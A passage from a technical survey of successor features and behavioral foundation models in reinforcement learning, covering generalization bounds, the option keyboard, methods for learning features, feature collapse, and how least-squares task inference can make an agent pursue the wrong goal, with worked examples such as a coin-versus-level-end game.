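This suggests storing enough policies that every possible task is close to a trained one. Barreto and colleagues describe this as covering the space of task vectors with balls, each centred on a trained task. But the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the designer wants a trained task within 0.1 of the new one on each weight. This requires five values per weight, or 25 policies for two features and 390,625 for eight.

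### When the agent also learns its features

The formula assumes that the features give the reward exactly. If the agent has to learn its features and task vectors as well, the reward they predict can be wrong too. Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, use an extended limit that they credit to Filos and colleagues:

2/(1−γ) × (φ_max × Δ_w + ‖w‖ × δ_ψ + (2−γ)/(1−γ) × δ_r).

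Here Δ_w is the distance to the nearest trained task, as before. The effect of δ_ψ, the error in the predicted features, is proportional to the length of the new task vector. The last term contains δ_r, the largest gap between the true reward and φ·w, and multiplies it by 1/(1−γ) a second time. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds 202 to the limit, about as much as the distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1) added for the robot.

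If the new task is one of the training tasks, Δ_w is zero but the other two terms remain, so an agent can fail on a task it has already learned. The rule picks the highest value in the table, so it favours any policy whose value the agent overestimates. An agent asked to find one object may then follow its policy for finding another.

Carvalho and colleagues saw failures on trained tasks in a simulated 3D playroom, where agents learned to find objects and to put one object near another. One version of their agent predicted each successor feature as a single number. It learned to find every object perfectly when it used the policy for the current task, but did very badly when it had to choose among all its policies. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to unstable predictions, because the features kept changing in size while the agent learned to predict their sums. The version that worked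 divided the possible sums into ranges and predicted a probability for each range.

### Universal successor features

Di Ventura and colleagues regard limited generalization across policies as the main obstacle to scaling this method. One remedy is a single network that can predict the features for policies the agent never stored. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) gave the network a task vector z as an extra input. The network's output, ψ(s, a, z), predicts the features the agent will meet if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the best policy for task z. The agent can evaluate that policy on a different task by multiplying the output by that task's vector w.

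The agent can also train on tasks that nobody has set. It observes the features at each step, so it can calculate what the reward would have been under any weights. The collecting robot could learn a policy for (1, 1) while its designer was rewarding only apples. It would still need some experience of the middle track, because it can't learn what is there from the weights alone.

When a new task arrives, the agent can set z equal to w, which makes the distance in the formula zero, but the network may predict badly for a vector it was not trained on. If the agent uses only the trained vectors, the network's predictions are more reliable but the distance is larger. Which choice is better depends on how smoothly the best behaviour changes from one task to the next.

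Borsa and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller in a new city who likes coffee and food. The traveller knows the best café, which serves no food, and the best restaurant, which serves no good coffee. Five other places offer both in different proportions, but the traveller has to spend time researching the area to find them. A traveller following a policy for coffee alone or food alone never does this research. With only those two policies, generalized policy improvement fell short of the best possible result on most of 50 test mixtures, even with perfect predictions, for the same reason that the robot never takes the middle track. The universal network, which had also trained on randomly drawn mixtures, soon came close to the best possible result.

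Borsa and colleagues ran their larger experiment in a 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only as images. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object. They then stopped its learning and gave it new mixtures, some with negative weights, so that it had to avoid certain objects for the first time. It did well on most of them. Choosing among the four trained policies generally worked better than setting z equal to the new w. Adding the new w to the four trained vectors was sometimes worse than using those four alone, especially when some weights were negative. Borsa and colleagues think prediction errors at the new vector are a likely reason. When the agent practised on a wider range of z around each training task, setting z equal to w became almost as good as using the trained policies.

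Adding policies therefore helps only if the agent accurately predicts their results. The features in this experiment were also ideal, since each one recorded that the agent had picked up a certain kind of object.

### The option keyboard

The agents described so far keep the same weights throughout a task. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) let the weights change during the task. They compare each basic skill to a piano key and each mixture of skills to a chord. A second learner, the player, chooses a weight vector. The keyboard then selects actions for those weights by generalized policy improvement until a special stop action has the highest value, and the player chooses again.

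Barreto and colleagues combine skills by mixing their goals rather than their movements. If an agent knows two ways of grasping an object, a blend of the two movements may miss the object. But adding a reward for walking to a reward for grasping favours walking while grasping, and subtracting the grasping reward from the walking reward favours walking with empty hands. The agent may then take an action that none of the original skills would have chosen.

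A learned player can handle tasks in which the agent should avoid something at one moment and approach it at another. But it can only choose among actions that score best in the stored predictions under some set of weights. At the robot's fork, no weights put the middle track strictly ahead, because a step onto it is a detour under both old policies. The keyboard also needs the right basic skills as its keys. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that earlier results relied on handcrafted keys, and instead derives a set of basic skills from the successor representation.

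The Successor Features Keyboard is a version in which the agent also learns the features and task vectors. Carvalho and colleagues trained it on 32 tasks in the playroom, 8 for finding an object and 24 for putting one object near another. The agent saw only images and had 46 actions. For a new task, its player switched the known task vectors on or off at each step and added up those that were on. This kept the mixtures close to tasks the agent knew.

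Each new task combined several old ones and gave a reward only when all of them were done. On a task with three placements, the agent needed over 100 million fewer frames of practice than two rival methods to reach similar performance. Without a curriculum of shorter tasks, it needed over 200 million fewer than the better rival. It had only limited success with four placements. The agent had to practise each new task, so these results show that it learned faster, but they don't show that it could pursue a new mixture correctly at the first attempt.

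### Which policies are enough?

If neither apples nor bottles can have a negative weight, the robot needs only three policies, one for each track. A fourth track with four apples and four bottles would never be the best choice. A set that contains an optimal policy for every allowed task vector is called a convex coverage set. An agent with such a set can always find a best policy for the new task, but the number of policies it needs often grows exponentially with the number of features.

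*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer policies. It starts with one policy and trains a player to make the best use of it. It then looks for tasks the player can't solve optimally, adds a policy for one of them, and repeats the process until no such tasks remain. It detects these tasks by checking whether some single action would earn more than the player can with its current policies.

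The method only has to check a limited number of weight vectors, which Alegre and colleagues call corner weights, because the largest shortfall for any set of stored policies always occurs at one of them. They include the points where different policies tie for the best value. The robot's apple and bottle policies tie when the two weights are equal, which is also where the middle track offers the greatest gain. The method would test that mixture, find the missing policy and store it.

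Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished set is never larger than the convex coverage set, and that it lets the player act optimally on every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The set can also represent the best policy for some other rewards, when that policy can be built by switching between policies that are optimal for weighted sums.

In a simulated mining task with three features, the agent came close to the best possible results with only two or three stored policies. In another experiment, a robot arm had to move a block, and the features were its distances from two, four, six or eight target locations. The method's lead over an earlier one, which stores a convex coverage set, grew with the number of features. It had this lead even though it spent half its practice on the player, which the earlier method doesn't have.

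The proof covers only weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Requiring them to add up to 1 is harmless, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. Requiring them to be zero or positive excludes the request for apples without bottles, which needs a negative weight on bottles. A designer who might want to penalize bottles later has to include "minus bottles" as a feature from the start.

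The player also makes the agent's goal less transparent. In one driving task, Alegre and colleagues asked for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane. While that lane was occupied, their agent used a policy for speed. It switched to a policy for the right lane after 10 steps and returned to the first after 20. The weights it used at any moment therefore differed from the requested weights. The designer can still read the task vector given to the player, but whether the player translates it correctly depends on training, much as it did for the agents that ran past the coin.

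### What the guarantees take for granted

The original guarantee depends on accurate predictions and on two assumptions about the new task. One is that the task's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the known features φ. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, identified this as a basic assumption to be relaxed. If the reward depends on a distinction that φ doesn't capture, adding more policies can't make up for it.

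The other assumption is that the dynamics stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit to worlds whose dynamics differ from those in training. One new term is small as long as a single stored task is close to the new one in both reward and dynamics. The other is small only if the dynamics of every stored task are close to the new ones, because any stored policy can determine the next action. This second term grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so it can be very large when the agent looks far ahead.

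Nikulski and colleagues gave their agent a second list of weights to describe the dynamics, and placed it in a grid of 12 squares where it sometimes slipped sideways. They trained it on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty per step, then tested it on many closely spaced combinations across the same range. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features with the same training. Both agents received the correct weights for each test, so the difference came from how well they could use the goal they were given.

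## Do learned features keep the distinctions that a future goal needs?

The collecting robot could take on many mixtures of apples and bottles because its designer had decided in advance that those were the things that mattered. A behavioral foundation model instead learns its features from recordings of an environment that contain no rewards, before anyone chooses a goal. If two states end up with the same features, as fresh and salt water might, no task vector can reward them differently.

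Features can also contain a distinction in a form that the weights can't use. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) give the example of an agent in a maze whose coordinates (x, y) describe its position completely. But with only these two features, every reward they can express has the form ax + by, which increases in one direction all the way to an outer wall, so no choice of a and b makes a spot in the middle the best place to be.

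Suppose instead that 12 rooms form a ring, numbered like the hours on a clock, and the agent can step either way. Room s has two features, cos(2πs/12) and sin(2πs/12). To send the agent to room g, the designer sets w to the features of room g. Then φ·w is 1 in room g and falls with every step away from it, so the agent takes the shortest route. Touati and colleagues point out that two such features are enough to reach any room in a ring of any size, and four are enough to reach any square of a two-dimensional grid. But the two features fail if the designer puts a reward in both room 3 and room 9. Those rooms are opposite each other, so their features add up to w = (0, 0), and the agent has no preference among the rooms.

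### Three ways to learn features

Laplacian eigenfunctions are functions that vary as slowly as possible over the graph of transitions, in which two states are neighbours if one directly follows the other. To learn them, a designer trains a network to produce similar features for consecutive states, while a second term in the loss keeps the features uncorrelated and equal in size. In the ring of rooms, the slowest functions are the sine and cosine above. These features preserve the large-scale layout of an environment but lose whatever changes quickly. They also lose the direction of time. The bottom of a slide is one step from the top, so the loss favours similar features for the two states, even if climbing back up takes twenty steps.

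Another approach is latent prediction. The agent encodes each state as a list of features and learns to predict the next step's features from the current ones and its action. This prediction doesn't depend on any particular policy. The features can contain anything predictable, and leaving out anything unpredictable lowers the loss.

Forward-backward representations learn the features and the successor features together. Touati and Ollivier introduced them in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). The method starts from the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous spaces, and approximates it by a product:

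m(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′).

Here m is the discounted frequency of the agent's visits to s′ after it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy for task z, relative to how common s′ is in the data. F is a list of d numbers summarizing where the agent is going, and B is a list of the same length summarizing a state it might reach. When a designer specifies a reward, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over its data to get the task vector z, then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method needs no separate objective for the features, although the agent still needs task vectors in training to define its policies. The method keeps the features that most affect where the agent will be in the long run.

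For example, suppose a traffic light switches between red and green at every step. Laplacian features are likely to omit it, because nothing changes faster. Latent prediction can include it without raising the loss, since the next colour follows from the present one, but including a light that changes at random would raise the loss. A small forward-backward representation is likely to omit both lights, because over a long future the agent will usually see about as much red as green whatever it does now. An agent whose goal is to cross only on green could therefore fail under any of these methods, depending on how the light changes.

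If the product FᵀB were exact, the agent would act optimally for every reward. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact product needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and a continuous space has infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards, because some pattern of rewards must average out to z = 0, as with rooms 3 and 9, and the agent then predicts a value of zero however large those rewards are.

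Zheng and colleagues also found that training can have trouble converging because F and the agent's policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns F and B only for the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once for each task. It scored 24% higher on average across ten benchmark domains.

A designer with some idea of the future goals can restrict the input to B. If B receives only the agent's position, the representation can cover every reward that depends only on position, and it uses no capacity for anything else. *TD-JEPA* (2025), a latent-prediction method, also uses one encoder for the information from which the agent chooses its actions and another for the features that define rewards. Such an agent could respond to a red light even if the designer had no reward feature for red and so couldn't give it a weight.

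Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of learning features for successor features. The agents learned from recorded data without rewards, then attempted 13 tasks, such as reaching goals in a maze or making a two-legged walker run, across four simulated environments. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of a conventional agent trained on the same data with rewards, and Laplacian features averaged 74%. The other methods did well in some environments and badly in others. Several failed in the maze, probably because their features amounted to the coordinates (x, y).

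### The best features for an unknown goal

These methods rest on intuitions about what makes a good feature. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) identifies the features that give the highest expected return when the goal is random. The analysis covers three families of goals. In the first, every state-action pair has its own random reward. In the second, the agent has to reach a single random target. In the third, a random number of positive or negative rewards are placed at random locations.

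Ollivier assumes that the agent stays near a reference policy, typically the one that gathered the data. At each step the agent receives a penalty of T times the divergence between its policy and the reference policy. When T is large, the agent changes its behaviour only slightly, and the results hold up to an error of order 1/T². The agent's loss from imperfect features is then proportional to the average squared error in its advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average behaviour in the same state. The best features are therefore the reward functions that create the largest advantages for their size.

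All three families have the same best features, because the expected loss depends only on the average squares of the rewards and the average products of pairs of rewards. The product of the rewards at two different places averages zero if all rewards are independent and average zero, and it is always zero if only one place has a reward. Ollivier scales the rewards so that the average squares match too. Scattered rewards multiply these averages by a common factor and add a constant to all of them. The constant doesn't change which features are best, because an equal reward everywhere gives no action an advantage.

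Which features keep the distinctions that a future goal needs depends on the discount factor γ. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features vary slowly over long distances. They resemble Laplacian eigenfunctions but generally differ from them unless transitions are reversible, and transitions are never reversible when the state includes a speed. With γ close to 0, the best features vary quickly, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions. A designer who keeps only slow features therefore assumes that the future goal will have a discount factor close to 1.

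Ollivier suggests that Laplacian features and forward-backward representations did best in the 2022 comparison because they came closest to this optimum. The result supports using them when nobody knows anything about the goal, but it applies only to average performance and to agents that stay very close to a reference policy.

Ollivier also proves that a common training error can't identify good features. This error is the gap between each of the agent's values and the next reward plus γ times the next value. For random rewards and random targets, the average squared gap depends only on the number of independent features, so the same number of good or useless features produces the same average error.

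*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) turns a related analysis into a learning method. Its agent calculates the immediate part of each action's advantage directly from the reward and uses learned features only for the delayed part. This leaves more of the agent's limited capacity for long-term consequences.

### Collapse

Training can also destroy distinctions that an agent's features contained at the start. The most direct way to learn features is to adjust φ and ψ together until ψ predicts φ correctly. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove that the prediction error can be zero even when the features don't distinguish any state from any other. For example, let γ = 0.5, and let φ be 1 and ψ be 2 in every state. The prediction ψ should equal the next feature plus half the next prediction, which is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the error is zero.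 This is an extreme case of collapse, in which features shrink to a few directions or a single point.

Chua and colleagues use rewards to prevent collapse. Their agent learns w by predicting the reward from φ, and learns its features by making ψ·w match the long-run value. Constant features can't do this when the reward differs between states. The agent learned well from images in mazes where the tasks changed during training. Other remedies, such as forcing the features to be uncorrelated or to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, sometimes slowed learning. But a loss based on rewards protects only distinctions that affect the rewards the agent has received so far. If fresh and salt water have always earned the same reward, the loss doesn't require the features to distinguish them.

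Collapse is still a problem. Nikulski and colleagues gave their agent its features, but they warn that features learned with this kind of loss could collapse. Forward-backward representations avoid the simplest form of collapse because the product of F and B has to match real visits, so F and B can't both be zero.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, found a milder collapse in latent prediction. They computed the prediction targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, a standard precaution against collapse, but the features of randomly chosen states still grew more alike during training. To counter this, they added a penalty that is zero when the average square of every feature is 1 and the average product of any two features is 0. Even a small weight on this penalty significantly improved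 the agent's returns.

A further experiment compared latent prediction with the penalty to forward-backward representations and to proto successor measures, another method that learns features by predicting future visits. Each agent had 512 features and attempted 16 tasks in four environments. Latent prediction with the penalty had a higher mean score than forward-backward representations on nine tasks and a lower one on seven. Its advantage also varied across 45 tasks with a simulated human body.

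The method did better when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, beating all its rivals on five of six such datasets. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to the rivals learning features by predicting the results of policies, which may choose actions that the data don't contain.

Jajoo and colleagues also prove that, given adequate data, the agent's return approaches the best possible as its training loss goes to zero. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it doesn't cover a goal that depends on a distinction the features leave out. The penalty makes the features differ from one another but doesn't determine which differences between states they record.

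### More features and better practice

Learning more features can preserve more distinctions, but the agent also has to learn how to act on each task vector. Designers usually let it practise on vectors drawn at random from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that this random sampling works less well as the number of features grows. Most random directions have little to do with anything the agent can influence. Suppose the agent's possible behaviours differ in only 10 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. On a random task with d features, the variance in return between policies is then 10/d on average. That is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000, so the agent has little evidence of which policy is better.

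Bendib and colleagues draw the training tasks from the data instead. They take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a task vector that favours that behaviour. They fit a distribution to many such vectors and train the agent on samples from it. Scores rose by 20% on average, and the method was better in 13 of 15 comparisons. It still worked with 1,000 features, while agents trained on random tasks almost completely failed in two of the three environments. Mixing random tasks back in generally made the results worse.

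The method makes it practical to keep more features, but it ties the agent's skill to the recorded behaviour. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that feasible but rarely observed behaviours may be underrepresented. Suppose the recordings show a delivery robot that nearly always drives through puddles. Its features may well represent puddles, but few of its training tasks would reward avoiding them. A designer who later wanted it to stay dry could give it the right task vector and still get a badly trained policy.

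Another way to organize features is to divide the network into modules. In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023), Carvalho and colleagues had each module learn and predict its own features. This network generalized better than undivided networks that learned successor features. However, a modular network may still not record a distinction that made no difference in training.

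### What a high average leaves out

Jajoo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can score high on many tasks and still lack features it needs for the next one. The first column below averages their scores over all 16 tasks, and the others show two individual tasks.

| Features | Average of 16 tasks | Walker: flip | Four-legged robot: jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 170 | 132 | 191 |
| Forward-backward | 576 | 977 | 567 |
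| Proto successor measures | 580 | 621 | 550 |
| Latent prediction with penalty | 586 | 493 | 733 |

The three kinds of learned features have almost the same average score, but the one with the highest average gets only half the best score on the flip. We can't tell from the scores whether its features lack something the flip requires or the agent learned a poor policy for it. Either way, someone who needed flips would have chosen badly by looking at the average.

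The gap can be much larger in theory. Tang and colleagues calculate the error in the delayed part of the advantage when an agent keeps only the best k features. They rank all possible features by a number σ, which measures how strongly the agent's present action influences that aspect of the future. For rewards of equal overall size, the squared errors are:

- on average: (γ/(1−γ))² × (σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …)/m
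- for the worst reward: (γ/(1−γ))² × σ²ₖ₊₁

Here m is the number of combinations of state and action the agent can encounter in the future. If m is 10,000 and the agent discards a single feature that matters, the squared error for the worst reward is 10,000 times the average. Choosing a different set of k features wouldn't reduce the worst-case error, because Tang and colleagues prove that the choice that minimizes the average error also minimizes the worst-case error.

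The worst reward for a representation is one that depends entirely on the feature it discards. A random reward is very unlikely to be close to this worst case, but designers don't choose goals at random. For example, the goal of crossing only on green depends heavily on the colour of a light. That colour doesn't affect whether a robot can stand, run or flip, so an agent could score very well on all of those tasks and still cross on red.

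A designer who knows what the goal depends on can check for this by recording the same crossing at red and at green and comparing the features. If the features are identical, no task vector will make the agent wait for green. If they differ, it may still be impossible to express the goal as a weighted sum of the features, as with the maze agent that had its exact coordinates.

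## What does the agent pursue when its features cannot express the reward?

If an agent's features cannot express the reward its designer gives it, the agent pursues the nearest reward they can express. It pursues that reward as competently as any other, so nothing visibly goes wrong.

The agent fits the reward to its features φ in a step called task inference. The designer labels a sample of states, often 10,000 or 50,000, with their rewards r. The agent then finds the task vector w that minimizes the average of (φ·w − r)². The solution is w = C⁻¹b, where C is the average of φφᵀ over the sample and b is the average of φr. The span of the features is the set of all rewards that some w can produce. If the true reward lies in the span, the fit is exact, and Touati and colleagues note that an agent with perfectly trained policies is then certain to act optimally. If the reward lies outside the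 span, least squares projects it onto the span and discards the part the features cannot express.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that w does not depend on which states the designer sampled if the reward is inside the span. If the reward is outside it, the choice of sample can change w drastically. Suppose an agent's only feature is 1 wherever there is water, and the designer's reward is 1 for fresh water and −1 for salt. The fitted weight is the average reward of the sampled states that have water. If nine in ten of them are fresh, w is 0.8, and the agent seeks out both kinds of water. If nine in ten are salt, w is −0.8, and it avoids both. With equal numbers, w is 0, and the agent has no goal. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe this last case as the extreme one and warn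 that a projection can remove crucial parts of a task even when some of the reward remains.

Labelling more states reduces only part of the error. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) splits the expected squared error into two terms. The first is the squared distance between the reward and the span of the features, which more labels do not reduce. The second is σ²m/N, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, m is the number of independent directions in the features, and N is the number of labelled states. With 100 directions and 10,000 labels, the second term is 1% of the noise variance.

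### The coin and the end of the level

An agent can also infer the wrong task when its features can express the reward. Suppose an agent plays a game like CoinRun, where trained networks ran past the coin, and has two features, "coin here" and "end of level here". The designer gives a reward of 1 for the coin. In all the labelled levels the coin lies at the end, so every labelled state has either features (1, 1) and a reward of 1 or features (0, 0) and a reward of 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these labels exactly. Of these pairs, standard least-squares routines return the one with the smallest sum of squares, w = (0.5, 0.5).

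Now put the coin 10 steps away in one direction and the end of the level 5 steps away in the other. Let the episode end at either, and discount by 0.9 for every step, including the first. The two options are worth:

- going to the coin: 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17
- going to the end: 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

The agent goes to the end, even though its predictions are correct and it has the skill to reach the coin. With w = (1, 0), the same agent would value the coin at 0.35 and the end at 0, so it would fetch the coin.

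A million more levels of the same kind would leave the weights at (0.5, 0.5). One labelled state with only one of the two features is enough to change them. If the designer adds a state at the end of a level with no coin, labelled 0, the second weight has to be 0 and the first has to be 1. Adding a coin in the middle of a level, labelled 1, has the same effect.

In practice, agents often keep the calculation stable by adding a penalty to the total squared error of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The ratio of the coin's weight to the end's weight is then 1 + m/λ, where m is now the number of labelled states that show the end without the coin. The number of ordinary levels does not affect the ratio, because those levels provide no evidence that distinguishes the coin from the end. The agent prefers the coin when the ratio exceeds 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.7. With λ = 1, one counterexample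 is therefore enough, regardless of the number of ordinary levels, whereas ordinary training in one of the grid worlds described earlier required the goals to be distinguishable in about 10% of levels.

All this assumes that the agent has separate features for the coin and the end. Suppose instead that it has a single feature, "coin or end here". Counterexamples lower that feature's weight equally for the coin and the end. The agent will go to whichever is nearer, even if the designer labels every state in the game.

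### When most states are worth nothing

In a typical sample, very few states earn a high reward, and least squares counts an error at any other state as heavily as an error at the goal. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues argue that the fit can therefore favor the majority at the expense of the goal, predicting high rewards for some worthless states and low rewards for the high-reward ones.

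For example, an office robot might describe each room by its number of windows and its number of desks. The designer wants the robot in the only room with two windows and a desk. Another room has two windows and no desk, and the ordinary rooms each have one window and one desk. No pair of weights fits all the rewards exactly. The last two columns give the predicted reward φ·w for samples with 1 and 100 ordinary rooms.

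| Room | Windows, desks | True reward | Predicted, 1 ordinary room | Predicted, 100 ordinary rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| No desk | 2, 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

With one ordinary room, the weights are (0.11, 0.33) and the robot goes to the wanted room. With 100, least squares gives desks a negative weight to bring the prediction for ordinary rooms close to zero. The weights become (0.20, −0.19), and the robot goes to the room without a desk. Weights of (1, 1) would still rank the wanted room first, but their total squared error would be larger however the designer scaled them.

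Tu and colleagues prove a limit on what such errors can cost. Let r̂ be the reward that the agent reconstructs as φ·w. Then

SubOpt ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞.

SubOpt is the true reward that the agent loses by following the best policy for r̂ instead of the best policy for r. ΔM is the difference between the two policies' discounted state visits, and ‖ΔM‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values over all states, for the starting state where that sum is largest. ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest gap between r̂ and r in any state.

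The limit follows from writing a policy's value as its visits multiplied by the rewards, summed over the states. The loss is then the sum of −ΔM·r. Since r = r̂ − Δr, this equals the sum of ΔM·Δr minus the sum of ΔM·r̂. The second sum can't be negative, because the agent's policy is the best one for r̂. The loss is therefore at most the sum of ΔM·Δr, which can't exceed the product in the formula. If the office robot makes just one visit, it visits the room without a desk instead of the wanted room, so two visit counts are each off by one and ‖ΔM‖₁ is 2. The largest reward error is 0.79, so the limit is about 1.6. The actual loss is 1.

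The loss is zero if the reconstructed reward is exact, but it's also zero if the two policies visit the same states, however wrong the reconstructed reward is. Least squares minimizes only the error in the reward. A designer can't directly minimize the difference between the states the two policies visit, because that would require knowing which states the best policy visits.

### Keeping the order of the rewards

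Tu and colleagues use the order of the rewards as a substitute. They divide the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and adjust the least-squares solution to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ·w) + log Σ_N exp(φ·w).

The first term mainly raises the lowest predicted rewards in G, and the second mainly lowers the highest ones in N. A third term penalizes predicted rewards that move far from the least-squares fit. The calculation takes about a second and does not change the agent's features or policies.

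They tested the method on OGBench, a suite of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks for agents that learn from recorded data. The tests covered nine environments, with five tasks each, and five kinds of features. Three were Laplacian, forward-backward and TD-JEPA features. The other two were ICVF, which learns from the outcomes of many possible intentions, and HILP, in which the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. The table shows average success rates in per cent for agents that received the state directly, not as an image.

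| Features | Least squares | With ranking loss | Largest drop in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 19.9 to 18.3 (single cube) |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 19.5 to 13.3 (single cube) |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 84.5 to 82.0 (single cube) |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 51.5 to 45.7 (large maze) |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | none |

Success fell in 8 of the 45 combinations of features and environment. The single-cube environment, where a robot arm must move a block, produced the largest drop for three kinds of features. It also produced the largest gain, from 20.3% to 55.9% with TD-JEPA. With camera images the averages also rose, though for ICVF only from 23.2% to 23.3%.

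Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the right order doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, so some failures are to be expected. In the coin game, weights of (0.6, 0.4) rank the coin above the end of the level, but the agent still values the end more (0.24 against 0.21) because it's closer. The best strength for the ranking loss also depends on the task. It should be strong when rewards are sparse, but when they are dense and vary from state to state, it's better to stay close to least squares.

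Another of their experiments shows how much of a failure can be due to the task vector alone. They trained HILP agents with between 25 and 1,000 features in a medium-sized maze, always using the same number of labels. With least squares, agents succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500. The ranking loss raised the success rate with 500 features to 79.6%, which shows that those agents were already able to reach the goals.

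When the designer knows the desired state, it may be better to skip the regression and use that state's features as the task vector. Tu and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated humanoid with 50 target poses. Least squares regression succeeded in 14% of cases, and using the target state's features succeeded in 50%. The ranking loss raised that to 52%.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the trained agent fixed and adjusts only the task vector. It uses a forward-backward representation to estimate the ratio between how often a policy would visit each recorded state and how often that state appears in the data. Weighting the recorded rewards by this ratio gives an estimate of the policy's true return without running it, and the method adjusts the task vector to raise that estimate. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 40.2% on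 OGBench, about the same as least squares, but success rose from 7.6% to 33.5% in one manipulation environment and fell from 69.9% to 51.9% in one maze.

### Learning the task by acting

These methods need labelled states in advance. An agent can instead collect rewards by acting, and use them to correct its task vector.

Sikchi and colleagues start from the least-squares vector and search for a better one. One of their methods, ReLA, splits the true value of an action into ψ·w and the value of the reward the projection left out. A small extra network learns the second part while the agent acts, and the agent shifts its task vector towards higher total value. The other method, LoLA, tries several nearby task vectors from the same starting state, for 100 or 250 steps each, and moves towards those that produced more reward.

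Across 64 simulated tasks, the methods improved on the original policies by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. ReLA often got worse before it improved. LoLA avoided this drop, but it has to reset the environment to an earlier state before each trial, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a robot in a kitchen.

Sikchi and colleagues also investigated why the original policies fell short. They searched for task vectors from scratch, for 3 million steps, using either the true reward or the reconstructed one, φ·w. The true reward consistently gave better results. When the agent searched on the reconstructed reward while acting, it sometimes ended up worse than the original policy, probably because φ·w is less accurate in states that the recordings don't contain. So the wrong reward was a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Searching on the reconstructed reward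 within the recordings improved two kinds of agent by roughly 10 to 15%, so those agents had apparently not learned the best policies even for rewards that their features could express.

The gains may not carry over to sparse rewards. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 episodes per task, which provide little evidence when an agent rarely reaches a goal. LoLA averaged 27.7% and ReLA 20.8%, compared with 28.7% for plain least squares and 35.1% for the ranking loss.

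Optimistic task inference, from Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, starts with no labels at all. At every step, the agent fits w to the rewards it has received so far and works out a confidence region, a set of task vectors that probably contains the right one. It then follows the policy that promises the most under the most favourable vector in that region. This amounts to maximizing

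ψ·ŵ + β √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

Here ŵ is the current estimate and V is the sum of φφᵀ over the states visited, plus the penalty λ on the diagonal. The second term is large for policies that lead to feature combinations the agent has rarely seen, and β sets its weight.

In the coin game, an agent that has seen only ordinary levels is very uncertain about the difference between the two weights. It goes to the nearer end of the level, receives no reward, and lowers the weight of the end. After one such visit, or several if β is large, it heads for the coin. The agent thus collects the counterexample that the designer left out, but it fails some episodes in the process.

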